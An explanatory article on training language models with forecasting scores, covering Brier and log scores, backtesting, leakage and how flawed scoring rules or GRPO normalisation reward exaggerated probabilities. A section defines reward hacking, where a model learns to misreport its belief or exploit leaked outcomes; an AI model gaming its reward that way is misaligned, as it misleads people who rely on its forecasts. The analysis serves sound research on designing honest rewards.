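# Reward hacking when language models are trained on forecasting scores

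## How are language models trained on forecasting scores?

A forecasting score measures how close a stated probability came to what later happened. Weather services and forecasting tournaments have long used such scores to grade people. In 2025 researchers began to train language models on them by reinforcement learning. In this method, the model attempts a task many times, a program gives each attempt a number (the reward), and the training software adjusts the model to make attempts like those with high rewards more likely. Developers had already used the method successfully in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer immediately. Forecasts are harder to grade because the answer arrives late and a single outcome reveals little about whether a probability such as 30% was sensible.

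A forecasting question is about a future event and comes with written rules for deciding the answer. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) used questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet real money on events. One question was whether Apple would launch an iPhone SE on February 19. Resolution is the official recording of a question's answer, and the resolver is the person, market or model that decides the answer.

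### One question through the training loop

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training system with a daily cycle. One example question is whether the highest temperature in Dallas on April 18 will be between 84 and 85°F.

The model receives the question at 20:00 on the evening before. This is the forecast date, and the model should not see anything that becomes known later. It must run at least one web search, and it then reads the results, reasons in writing and states a probability. A rollout is one complete attempt, from reading the question to stating a probability. Han and colleagues collect four rollouts per question, which differ because the model picks each next piece of text partly at random. For example, the four rollouts might give probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30% and 60%.

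At 20:30 on April 18, a program looks up the answer at the source website and records 1 for yes or 0 for no. Over five days of observation, 35.65% of the questions had no retrievable answer at that hour, and Han and colleagues discarded them. For the others, the program squares the difference between each stated probability and the outcome. The result is the Brier score, and because lower is better, the reward is its negative. If the Dallas answer is no, the four rollouts have Brier scores of 0.01, 0.04, 0.09 and 0.36. A rollout that never states a valid probability receives −1, the worst possible reward.

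The training software then updates the language model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine how probable each next piece of text is. For any rollout, the software can calculate which small change in each weight would make that text more probable. A policy-gradient update changes the weights in that direction for rollouts with above-average reward, and in the opposite direction for rollouts with below-average reward. The further a rollout's reward is from the average, the larger the change. In the Dallas example, the average Brier score is 0.125. The 10% rollout scored 0.115 better than average and the 60% rollout scored 0.235 worse, so the largest change makes text like the 60% rollout less likely.

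Training never shows the model a correct line of reasoning. Each rollout gets a single reward for the whole response, so one that misread the weather report but still ended at 10% gets the same credit as one that read it correctly and ended at 10%.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is the training algorithm that compares the rewards of several rollouts on the same question. Its original version also divides each reward difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, but most developers of forecasting models have dropped that step. Turtel and colleagues got their best results from a related algorithm, ReMax, which compares each reward with a learned estimate.

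Luck affects every update. If the temperature in Dallas had reached 84.5°F, the 60% rollout would have received the most reward, even if 10% was the better forecast given the evidence. When 10% is a sound forecast, the event still happens one time in ten, but over thousands of questions the lucky and unlucky updates largely cancel. The essay *We should be scaling RL on forecasting* compares this to ordinary language model training, where the model predicts the next word of a text and a good prediction sometimes scores badly because the writer made a typo. Smaller updates towards the end of training average out that noise.

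### The Brier score and the log score

The log score is the main alternative to the Brier score. It is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so it is zero or negative. Higher scores are better. The table gives both scores for three forecasts of rain.

| Stated chance of rain | Brier score if it rains | Brier score if it stays dry | Log score if it rains | Log score if it stays dry |
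|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | −0.36 | −1.20 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.61 |

Suppose the true chance of rain is 70%. A forecaster who says 70% will get an average Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better, compared with 0.25 for saying 50% and 0.29 for saying 99%. The log score ranks the three forecasts in the same order. Both scores are strictly proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score only by reporting the probability they believe.

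The Brier score and the log score differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. The Brier score of a single forecast can never be worse than 1, but the log score has no lower limit, so a forecaster who says 100% and is wrong scores minus infinity. In training, one such extreme reward can distort an update. The forecasting company Mantic tried both scores and reports in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a March 2026 guest post for Thinking Machines, that the Brier score made training more stable. It suggests this may be because a bounded reward makes the updates less erratic.

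Researchers usually also report calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Calibration alone is a weak test, because a forecaster who always states the long-run average can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones.

### Backtesting in place of waiting

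Han and colleagues could wait for their answers because they chose questions that resolve the next day. A question about an election a year away would produce no reward until then, and a training run needs thousands of rewards. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, call waiting too slow for this reason. They instead use backtesting, which means asking a model about events that happened after its training ended. The model's weights stopped changing at that point, so it should not know the outcomes, even though its developers can look them up.

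The developers then have to reconstruct what was known before each question resolved. Turtel and colleagues picked a random date between the opening and scheduled close of each Polymarket question and gave the model news headlines from before that date. They showed it each question only once, in chronological order, because repeated passes taught it the outcomes. Chandak and colleagues supplied only news articles published at least a month before each question resolved. Mantic used research software to gather and store the evidence for every question in advance, so its model learned only to turn a fixed set of evidence into a probability.

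In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model that searches a dated news archive itself and forecasts the same event on several dates before it resolves, with more of the archive available each time. Each resolved event therefore provides several training tasks. On one of their two test sets, training on several dates per event gave a Brier score of 0.626, compared with 0.668 for training on one date per event.

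Training on forecasting scores depends on keeping information from after the forecast date away from the model. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) counts a forecast as admissible only if it rests on information available before that date. Leakage occurs when the model receives information about the outcome that would not have been available then.

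### The main training runs

Most of the detailed published work on this kind of training comes from five projects, all of which base their reward on the Brier score.

| Project | Model | Training questions | Reward | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 10,000 from Polymarket, plus 100,000 that a language model generated from news and similar sources | Negative Brier score | Brier score of 0.190 on 1,265 new questions; 0.215 before training |
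| OpenForecaster, by Chandak and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | About 52,000 generated from news, plus 2,000 from the forecasting site Metaculus | Accuracy plus an adapted Brier score; Brier score alone on yes-or-no questions | Better Brier score than the much larger gpt-oss-120b on 302 new questions |
| Mantic's run, in Thinking Machines' guest post | gpt-oss-120b | About 10,000 generated yes-or-no questions | Brier score | Metaculus baseline score up from 38.6 to 45.8 |
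| FutureWorld, by Han and colleagues | Three models with 3 to 8 billion weights | 500 a day for eight days, from public websites | Negative Brier score | Accuracy, Brier score and calibration generally improved from day to day |
| AlphaBet, by Ye and colleagues | GLM-4.5-Air | 1,028 Polymarket events, forecast on 3,965 event-date pairs | Negative Brier score, with penalties for format errors | Brier score down from 0.731 to 0.626 on one test set and from 0.612 to 0.528 on another |

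These scores cannot be ranked against each other. AlphaBet's questions often have more than two possible answers, and its Brier score adds up the squared differences between forecast and outcome for every answer. Even on a yes-or-no question, this gives twice the score of counting only one answer. On AlphaBet's first test set, giving every possible answer equal probability scores 0.771, so the untrained model, at 0.731, was only slightly better.

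Turtel and colleagues scored 0.190 by combining seven forecasts per question. This beat o1, a leading OpenAI model at the time, which scored 0.202. The Polymarket price at the same moment scored 0.151, much better than any model.

The baseline score in Mantic's row is a rescaled log score. A forecaster who answers 50% on every question gets 0, and one with perfect foresight gets 100. Mantic trained the model on the Brier score but tested it on this one, which makes it less likely that the model merely adapted to quirks of the Brier score. Without the prepared research and Mantic's tools for building a probability distribution, the same training added only about 3 points.

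OpenForecaster answers each question with a name or a place and gives the probability that the answer is right. Chandak and colleagues added a reward for accuracy alone because without it the model made too few guesses on hard questions.

Ye and colleagues also checked where their improvement came from. They gave the articles found by the trained and untrained models to several other readers, and the trained model's articles improved the Brier score by 0.011 to 0.016, depending on the reader. When both models forecast from identical articles, the trained model's score was better by 0.058 to 0.060. Most of the improvement therefore came from how the trained model turned articles into probabilities, and a smaller part came from better research.

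### How AI forecasters compare with people

By late 2026 the best AI forecasters were roughly as good as the best human forecasters. The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest that *Announcing Metaculus Summer 2026 FutureEval Bot Tournament* describes as the most popular human tournament on the site. Bots may enter but cannot win prizes. In September 2026 an AI won it for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026). On August 20, shortly before the summer season ended, bots held five of the top ten places (de Neufville, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026).

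The result was closer to a draw in FutureEval, a Metaculus series that sets bots against paid professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin that chance could easily produce (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals had led by 20 points. Professionals still took the top four places when Wilson ranked everyone individually. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported a similar result on a third test, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

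These contests do not measure how much training on forecasting scores helps. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the leading entrants are usually specialised systems that add forecasting software to a language model. Some had no forecasting training. Mantic's system, for example, used off-the-shelf models when it beat most professional forecasters in the fall 2025 Metaculus Cup, and the company turned to reinforcement learning to see whether it could improve on those models.

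### Why developers want this reward

Much chatbot training relies on people or other models to judge which of two answers is better, and a model can learn to please these judges with confident or flattering prose. Forecasts can instead be scored against outcomes, such as the temperature in Dallas, which don't depend on how persuasive the forecast was. Han and colleagues stress that outcomes provide feedback cheaply because they require no human annotation. Outcomes are also plentiful. Han and colleagues' system found about 2,000 candidate questions a day, and Chandak and colleagues drew their questions from about 248,000 news articles.

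Forecasting is also attractive because its questions can cover many subjects, including elections, prices, wars and football. Mathematics and programming have checkable answers but cover a narrow slice of what people want from a model. In *Reinforcement Learning on Forecasting Will Give Us a Superhuman Forecaster*, ivy0 gives this limitation as a reason to move on to forecasting. There is also some evidence that the benefits of this training extend beyond forecasting. OpenForecaster became better calibrated on tests of factual knowledge and scientific reasoning, and Chandak and colleagues suggest using this to make models admit when they do not know.

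Although this reward is easy to compute, a badly reasoned forecast on a yes-or-no question often earns it anyway, whereas a wrong proof rarely ends in the right number. Models can therefore collect reward without learning to reason properly. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls this the problem of a simple reward structure.

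### What reward hacking means for a forecaster

Reward hacking is earning more reward without serving the reward's purpose. In forecasting, that purpose is to produce probabilities that people can rely on before the answer is known. Reward hacking does not require intent. A policy-gradient update reinforces whatever text came before a higher reward, so a model can acquire a bad habit without anything resembling a plan. In forecasting, this can happen because of three gaps between the reward and its purpose.

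The forecast that training rewards can differ from the model's honest belief. "Belief" here can mean the target that Ye and colleagues define, which is the best possible forecast given the evidence the model has gathered. A flawed scoring formula can reward a different number more. Even when the formula is sound, the training algorithm can distort the incentive, as when plain GRPO drove many of Turtel and colleagues' forecasts to exactly 0 or 1.

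The questions used for training also differ from the ones that matter. Prediction markets have a disproportionate number of questions about American politics, and each market has its own specialities. Chandak and colleagues mention cryptocurrency prices on Polymarket and sports on Kalshi. Skill at these may not carry over to a question about a new disease or a change in the law. In backtesting, the answer to each question already exists somewhere, so a model can score well by finding it, but that ability is no use for a question whose answer does not exist yet.

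Finally, the reward depends on the recorded outcome, which can differ from what happened. News articles report some events late, websites publish wrong figures, and written rules leave some cases undecided. During OpenForecaster's training, a small language model judged whether each answer matched the recorded one. Chandak and colleagues checked such judgements by hand and found at least 95% of them accurate. Random errors mostly add noise, but systematic errors are worse because a model gets more reward for predicting the mistaken record than for predicting the event.

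## When does a score reward an honest probability?

The Brier score and the log score are both strictly proper, so they reward honest probabilities. But averaging scores over several dates, dividing them by a benchmark's score or ignoring some outcomes can each make a number other than the honest probability the best answer. Training then moves a model towards that number, even if the software works as its developers intended.

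### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Suppose an event has probability p and the forecaster states r. With probability p the event happens and the Brier score is (1 − r)². With probability 1 − p it does not happen and the Brier score is r². The expected score is therefore

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

Multiplying out either side gives p − 2pr + r². The term p(1 − p) comes from the uncertainty of the event and doesn't depend on the forecaster's report. The term (r − p)² is the penalty for misreporting. It is zero when r equals p and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

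The average penalty for misstating a probability is the square of the error, so small errors add very little. If the true chance of rain is 70%, saying 75% adds only 0.0025 on average, and the 75% forecast scores better every time it rains. The honest forecast's expected advantage reaches twice its standard error only after roughly 1,300 such questions.

For a person, p is a belief, and the formula shows which number that person should state. The argument also works for a model without assuming that it has beliefs. Among questions the model cannot distinguish, some fraction will resolve yes, and the model earns the highest average reward by stating that fraction.

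### The log score and the general rule

Under the log score, the expected reward for stating r is p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r). Its slope is p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), which is zero only when r equals p. The cost of misreporting is

p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r))

Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It penalizes errors near 0% and 100% much more than the Brier score does. A forecaster who says 0.1% when the true probability is 1% loses 0.00008 under the Brier score and 0.014 under the log score. A forecaster who says 50.9% when the true probability is 50% also loses 0.00008 under the Brier score, but only 0.00016 under the log score.

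There are infinitely many other proper scores, and a single recipe produces them all. It starts with a convex function G, which is a curve that never bends downwards. If G′ is the slope of the curve, the rewards for stating r are

- G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r) if the event happens
- G(r) − rG′(r) if it does not

When the true probability is p and the model reports r, the expected reward is G(r) + (p − r)G′(r). This is the height at p of the tangent to G at r. A convex curve never lies below its tangents, so the expected reward is at most G(p), and reporting r = p achieves this maximum. If G has no straight stretches, every other report gives a lower expected reward, and the score is strictly proper. The negative Brier score comes from G(p) = −p(1 − p), and the log score comes from G(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

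According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy published the first general version of this result in 1956, for events with a finite number of possible outcomes. Leonard Savage made it part of a theory of subjective probability in 1971. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) extended it to almost any kind of forecast and proved the converse, that every proper score has this form, apart from some that give infinite values.

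The choice of proper score determines which errors matter most. Suppose people take an umbrella when the chance of rain is above some threshold, which depends on how much they mind carrying it and how much they mind getting wet. Schervish showed in 1989 that a proper score is a weighted sum of the losses from such decisions over all possible thresholds. As Gneiting and Raftery explain, the Brier score weights every threshold equally. The log score gives a threshold q a weight of 1/(q(1 − q)), so a threshold of 1% counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%.

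### When the weight depends on the outcome

An outcome-dependent weight is any factor that makes a forecast count more under one outcome than under another. Suppose an evaluator multiplies the Brier score by w1 if the event happens and by w0 if it does not. The expected score becomes

p·w1·(1 − r)² + (1 − p)·w0·r²

Let W stand for p·w1 + (1 − p)·w0, and let p* stand for p·w1/W. The expected score is then W times

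p*(1 − r)² + (1 − p*)r²

This is the ordinary expected Brier score for an event whose probability is p*. The forecaster cannot change W, so the best report is

p* = p·w1 / (p·w1 + (1 − p)·w0)

The same steps work for the log score and every other strictly proper score. The result is easier to remember as odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. The weights multiply the honest odds by w1/w0.

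| Belief | Best report if w1/w0 is ½ | If it is 2 | If it is 10 | If it is 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 18% | 53% | 74% |
| 50% | 33% | 67% | 91% | 96% |
| 90% | 82% | 95% | 99% | 99.6% |

Weights do no harm if the evaluator fixes them before the outcome is known. Counting every election question three times gives elections more influence on training but does not change the best answer to any question. Selecting questions by how they resolved does change the best answer, because a developer who keeps every question that resolved yes and deletes half of those that resolved no has given yes outcomes twice the weight of no outcomes (w1/w0 = 2). Ye and colleagues removed standard-deviation normalisation from GRPO because it can also act as an outcome-dependent weight.

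The most extreme case is w0 = 0, when forecasts count only if the event happens. The best report is then 100% for any event that is possible. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, argue that the public often judges experts this way, because attention turns to forecasts after a disaster. Experts judged only then do best by always predicting disaster. One of the paper's examples is the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. An Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter for not warning the public, although the country's supreme court later acquitted the scientists.

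Lerch and colleagues also simulated 10,000 forecasts of a number whose typical spread was 1. One forecaster made the best possible use of the available information, and another added 2.5 to each of those forecasts. Over all outcomes, the good forecaster had a mean squared error of 0.67 and the biased one had 6.96. On the highest 5% of outcomes alone, the biased forecaster had the lower error, 1.61 compared with 2.12. This advantage disappeared when the number was highly predictable, because a good forecaster could then predict the extreme values.

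An evaluator can still emphasise extremes without rewarding exaggeration. In *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) proposed treating a numerical forecast as a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the temperature will exceed 30°C, 31°C, 32°C and so on. The evaluator gives the high thresholds more weight before the temperature is known. When Lerch and colleagues applied this score to their simulation with the weight on high values, the good forecaster again did better, scoring 0.018 against 0.575 (lower is better).

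### The participation-weighted Brier score

Good Judgment Open is a public website where volunteers forecast world events and can update their forecasts daily. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) found that the site's scoring rule included a weight that depended on the outcome. The site averaged each forecaster's daily Brier scores and multiplied the average by the participation rate, the share of the time the question was open during which the forecaster had a forecast in place. A question closed when it resolved, even if that was months before the scheduled date.

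Suppose a question can stay open for a year but closes as soon as the event happens. A forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that it will happen two weeks from now, and that otherwise it will not happen at all. If it happens, the forecast for those two weeks covers the question's entire life and has a weight of 1. If it does not, the same two weeks are only 2 out of 52 and have a weight of 1/26. The best forecast for the first two weeks is

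0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9/26) = 74%

The forecaster should therefore state 74% for two weeks and then 0%. This gives an expected score of 0.026, compared with 0.081 for honestly stating 10% at the start.

The distortion increases with the scheduled length of the question. Sempere and Lawsen consider an event that has a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question. Their formula gives a best first-day report of about 88%, far above 1%. They print 99.86% because they mistakenly entered the probability as 1 instead of 0.01. They point out that a question about nuclear war, asked at the start of the Cuban missile crisis, would have had this structure.

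The rule can also reward extremising, which means moving forecasts away from 50%. Sempere and Lawsen constructed an event with a 25% chance of happening each day for four days. The honest forecasts start at 68% and fall to 58%, 44%, 25% and 0%. Replacing them with 75%, 65%, 35%, 20% and 0% improved the expected score from 0.193 to 0.182, where lower is better. Under a corrected rule, the honest forecasts scored better, at 0.154 compared with 0.160. Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project used extremising to win a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Part of its measured benefit could therefore have come from the scoring rule, although Sempere and Lawsen expect that part to be small.

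The evidence that people responded to the incentive is thin. Sempere and Lawsen point to one question on Good Judgment Open, about whether Prayut Chan-o-cha would cease to be prime minister of Thailand by April 23, 2021. The consensus forecast was too high at first, as the scoring rule would encourage, but forecasters might have just overestimated the risk. Sempere and Lawsen do not think anyone consciously responded to the incentive. People who happen to forecast in the rewarded way rise in the rankings, and others treat their scores as feedback and adjust. Reinforcement learning could produce the same habit in a model, because it also reinforces whatever scored well.

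Good Judgment, the company behind the site, told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the problem. It had raised it with IARPA during the tournament, but the other participants voted against correcting it. The company also said that its professional superforecasters used a separate platform with a proper score.

Dividing by the question's scheduled length instead of its actual length corrects this. Two weeks of a one-year question then have a weight of 2/52 whether or not the event happens, so forecasters again do best by reporting their honest probabilities. The disadvantage is that questions that resolve early count for less. Metaculus already scored this way in 2021, and it added an explanation to its FAQ because so many new users were surprised.

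### Averaging a model's scores over several dates

Developers can make the same mistake in model training when they score several forecasts of one event. Suppose a model forecasts on the first day of each month from September to December whether a minister will resign by the end of the year. The minister has a 20% chance of resigning in September and no chance after that. If the minister resigns, the developers have only one forecast to score, but otherwise they have four.

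A developer who wants every question to count equally may average the scores within each question. The September forecast then has a weight of 1 if the minister resigns and 1/4 if the minister stays. The best-scoring September forecast is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25), or 50%, although the honest forecast is 20%.

Adding the scores instead of averaging them removes the problem, because the September forecast has a weight of 1 in both cases. Ye and colleagues add the scores in AlphaBet and prove that the honest forecast on every date gives the best expected total. The proof requires that no information about the outcome leaks to the model. The dates need not have independent outcomes, because the expected total is the sum of the expected scores even when one outcome decides them all.

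Developers who use only one date per question can make the same error. If they pick a date at random from those before the actual resolution, they will always pick September when the minister resigns and pick it a quarter of the time otherwise. Over many questions, this produces the same 50% forecast. Turtel and colleagues avoided the error by drawing their dates from the period up to the scheduled close. The distortion follows mathematically from the averaging, but researchers have not observed it in a trained model.

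### Absolute error and accuracy

Absolute error is the distance between the stated probability and the outcome. Unlike the Brier score, it doesn't square that distance, so it rewards extreme forecasts. Someone who believes 70% expects an error of 0.42 from saying 70% but only 0.30 from saying 100%. Forecasters minimize their expected error by saying 100% whenever their belief is above 50% and 0% whenever it is below. The linear score, which is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, has the same defect. Gneiting and Raftery warn that it is improper despite its intuitive appeal.

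Accuracy at a 50% threshold counts a forecast as correct if it was on the right side of 50%. This score is proper but not strictly proper. A forecaster who believes 70% gets the best expected score by saying 70%, but would get the same score by saying 51% or 100%. Accuracy therefore gives a model no reason to choose a sensible probability over an exaggerated one, or the reverse.

Accuracy is still safe to add to a strictly proper score. The honest report does at least as well as any other on accuracy and better than any other on the strictly proper score, so it has the best total. The same is true of any sum of a proper and a strictly proper score. OpenForecaster's accuracy term depends on which answer the model names, not on the probability it attaches, so it cannot change the best probability for that answer.

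Adding an improper score to a proper one can reward a model for misreporting its belief. If a developer penalises the Brier score and the absolute error equally, a model that believes an event is 70% likely gets the best expected score by reporting 90%. Penalties for bad formatting do not have this effect as long as the model can state every probability in a valid format. Ye and colleagues prove that their format penalties leave the best forecasts unchanged, although the penalties can change how training reaches them.

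### Calibration error

Calibration error, the gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, is a poor reward. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an election in which 100 cardinals choose one of themselves as pope. One forecaster gives every cardinal a 1% chance. Exactly 1% of the cardinals become pope, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated despite knowing nothing about any of them.

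A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5% to each of the other 95. One in five of the favourites wins, which is 20% rather than 10%, and none of the others do. This forecaster has a worse calibration error than the first but a much more useful forecast. Proper scores correctly rank the better-informed forecaster higher, with an average Brier score of 0.0085 against 0.0099 for the first forecaster, and an average log score of −0.032 against −0.056.

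Forecasters can also improve a poor calibration record by deliberately misstating probabilities. If only 60% of the events they rated at 80% have happened, they can give 80% to some events they are certain will happen. The share of their 80% forecasts that come true then rises towards 80%, so their calibration error falls even though the new forecasts are wrong. Training a model on calibration error over large batches of questions would reward the same behavior.

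### Dividing by a benchmark's score

A skill score measures how much a forecaster improves on a simple reference, such as the long-run average. For the Brier score, the usual formula is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's score to the reference's score on the same questions. Gneiting and Raftery note that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper.

Dividing by the reference forecast's score weights errors differently depending on the outcome. Suppose the reference forecast is 10%, and a forecaster with better information believes 30%. The formula divides by the reference's Brier score, which is 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it does not. Errors therefore count 81 times as much when the event does not happen, and the better-informed forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting about 0.5% instead of 30%.

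The distortion weakens when the formula sums scores over many questions before dividing, because a single outcome then barely affects the divisor. With 100 questions of this kind, the best report is about 29%. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the benefit of misreporting becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows. A developer who divided rewards question by question would still have the full distortion. Subtracting the reference's score avoids the distortion for any number of questions, because the forecaster cannot change the amount subtracted.

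### Log scores with a floor

A common way to keep the log score from reaching minus infinity is to set a minimum probability. In a side experiment, Ye and colleagues treated any probability below 0.1% for the actual outcome as 0.1%, so the worst possible score was about −6.9. They prove that this version of the score is not proper.

Suppose an event has a 0.05% chance of happening. If it happens, a forecaster who said 0.05% and one who said 0% get the same score, because the floor applies to both. If it does not happen, the one who said 0% gets a perfect score and the honest one gets slightly less. Saying 0% is therefore better than reporting the honest probability, and this remains true for beliefs above the floor, up to about 0.27%.

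The gain is tiny, but it always comes from moving the forecast in the same direction, so it would teach a model to describe rare disasters as impossible. If a score needs a floor, which the Brier score does not, a better solution is to round the forecast itself, so that 0% counts as 0.1% whether or not the event happens. The score is then proper, although it cannot distinguish between forecasts below 0.1%.

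The log score can also go wrong in the other direction when forecasters predict a number. They may state a probability density, a curve whose area over any range is the probability that the number falls in it. A narrow enough spike can reach any height while the total area under the curve stays at 1. If the answers can take only certain values, such as whole numbers, a forecaster can put spikes on those values and get enormous log scores. Gneiting and Raftery report this problem in a 2005 prediction contest. It disappears if forecasters must give probabilities for the possible values instead of a density.

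### What a proper score does not guarantee

Under a strictly proper score, a forecaster who wants the highest average score does best by reporting the probability they believe. This may not hold for a forecaster competing for a first-place prize. The score also does not ensure that an honest forecast is good. A model that has read nothing about a question can honestly forecast 50%, and no other forecast would give it a better expected score.

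Ye and colleagues divide the shortfall from an ideal forecast into two parts. The information gap comes from available evidence that the model did not find. The reporting gap comes from stating a probability other than the best one given the evidence it did find. For a given set of evidence, a model maximizes its expected reward under a strictly proper score by closing the reporting gap. Such a score also rewards finding more evidence, but the reward may be small. Under the Brier score, research that moves a forecast from 50% to either 40% or 60% improves the expected score by only 0.01. Research that moves it to either 10% or 90% improves it by 0.16.

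The LessWrong post *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information* shows that, under the log score, the expected gain from learning something is proportional to the information it provides about the answer. A developer can therefore increase the reward for research by multiplying all the scores by a larger number. This matters if training also penalises long answers or frequent searches, because research then raises the total reward only if the gain from a better forecast exceeds those penalties.

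A proper scoring rule also doesn't ensure that the questions are worth asking. For example, honest probabilities for thousands of football matches don't help anyone plan for an epidemic.

Finally, proper scores can give less credit for predicting rare events well than for predicting common ones well. Paleka and colleagues describe a test with 50 questions about events that happen half the time and 50 about events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster who always states these base rates gets an average Brier score of 0.25 on the first group and 0.0475 on the second. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who predicts the second group perfectly but states the base rate for the first gets 0.125 overall, which is worse than the roughly 0.10 for one who states the base rate for the second group but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the first. The difference is smaller under the log score, where the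 most that a forecaster can gain over the base rate on a 5% event is 29% of the most they can gain on a 50% event, compared with 19% under the Brier score.

Developers who care about rare disasters can multiply the scores on all questions about them by a fixed number. This keeps the reward proper if they choose the questions by subject and not by whether a disaster occurred. The extra weight does not necessarily make it easier to identify the better forecaster. In most of the simulations by Lerch and colleagues, statistical tests using proper scores weighted towards extreme values were no better at this than tests using ordinary scores.

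## How can the training algorithm undo a proper score?

A strictly proper score favours honest forecasts only if the training algorithm uses the score unchanged. The original form of GRPO rescales the scores within each group of rollouts before updating the model, and this rewards exaggerated forecasts even when the score is the Brier score or the log score. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, traced the problem to standard-deviation normalisation, the step that divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

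### From scores to updates

As in the Dallas temperature example, GRPO first subtracts the group's average score from each rollout's score. It then divides each difference by the standard deviation of the group's scores plus a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The result is the rollout's advantage. The update makes the rollout's text more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The table shows both steps for the four Dallas forecasts.

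| Forecast | If no: before division | If no: after division | If yes: before division | If yes: after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.115 | +0.83 | −0.285 | −1.19 |
| 20% | +0.085 | +0.61 | −0.115 | −0.48 |
| 30% | +0.035 | +0.25 | +0.035 | +0.15 |
| 60% | −0.235 | −1.69 | +0.365 | +1.53 |

Before the division, the numbers vary more if the answer is yes (a standard deviation of 0.239) than if it is no (0.139). Most of these forecasts are low, so a yes is the bigger surprise and causes larger corrections, which is how the Brier score discourages overconfidence. The division makes the standard deviation 1 in both cases and so removes the extra correction for a surprise.

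Subtracting the average does no harm. Subtracting the same number from every rollout's score would push the probability of every possible response in the same direction, but those probabilities must total 100%, so on average the pushes cancel. Ye and colleagues prove that the average update keeps its direction for any group of two or more rollouts. The update shrinks because each rollout's own score is part of the average it is compared with. With four rollouts, it is three quarters of its full size.

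The division does harm because the divisor depends on the outcome. In the Dallas group, the division multiplies the score differences by 1/0.139 if the answer is no and by 1/0.239 if it is yes. Any weight that depends on the outcome multiplies the odds of the best forecast by the ratio of the yes factor to the no factor, which is 0.58 here. If the evidence supports 10%, the best forecast for this group becomes 6%.

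The same division does less damage in mathematics, where GRPO first became popular. The correct answer to a problem is fixed, so the divisor cannot depend on luck. Dividing changes how much each problem counts, but the correct answer still gets the highest reward.

### Why the forecasts keep moving towards 0% or 100%

The distortion also reinforces itself. The following calculation illustrates this, but it is not a published result, and it assumes that the forecasts in a group are close together.

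Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7 and each rollout reports a probability r near 0.7, with a small standard deviation s across rollouts. If the event happens, the Brier reward is −(1 − r)², whose slope at r = 0.7 is 2 × 0.3, so the rewards have a spread of about 0.6s. If the event does not happen, the reward is −r², the slope is −2 × 0.7, and the spread is about 1.4s. The ratio of the first spread to the second is 0.3 to 0.7.

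Dividing by them gives the two outcomes weights of 1/0.3 and 1/0.7. The best report is then

(0.7/0.3) / (0.7/0.3 + 0.3/0.7) = 0.845

The rollouts had already reached the right answer of 70%, but training now moves them towards 84.5%. Once they cluster there, the spreads are in the ratio 0.155 to 0.845, and the target moves to 92.7%. The next targets are 96.7% and 98.6%. Each step multiplies the target's odds by 7/3, the odds of the event, so the target keeps rising towards 100%.

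The average advantage shows why nothing stops this. Let m be the centre of the cluster and p the true probability. Without the division, a rollout that reports r, slightly different from m, has an average advantage of about 2(p − m)(r − m). This is zero once m equals p, so the forecasts stay there. With the division, the average advantage is about

(2p − 1)(r − m)/s

Under this formula, higher reports get positive advantages whenever p is above 50%, and lower reports do whenever p is below 50%, regardless of how high or low the forecasts already are. The formula therefore doesn't favor the honest forecast. In effect, the division has turned the Brier score into the improper linear score.

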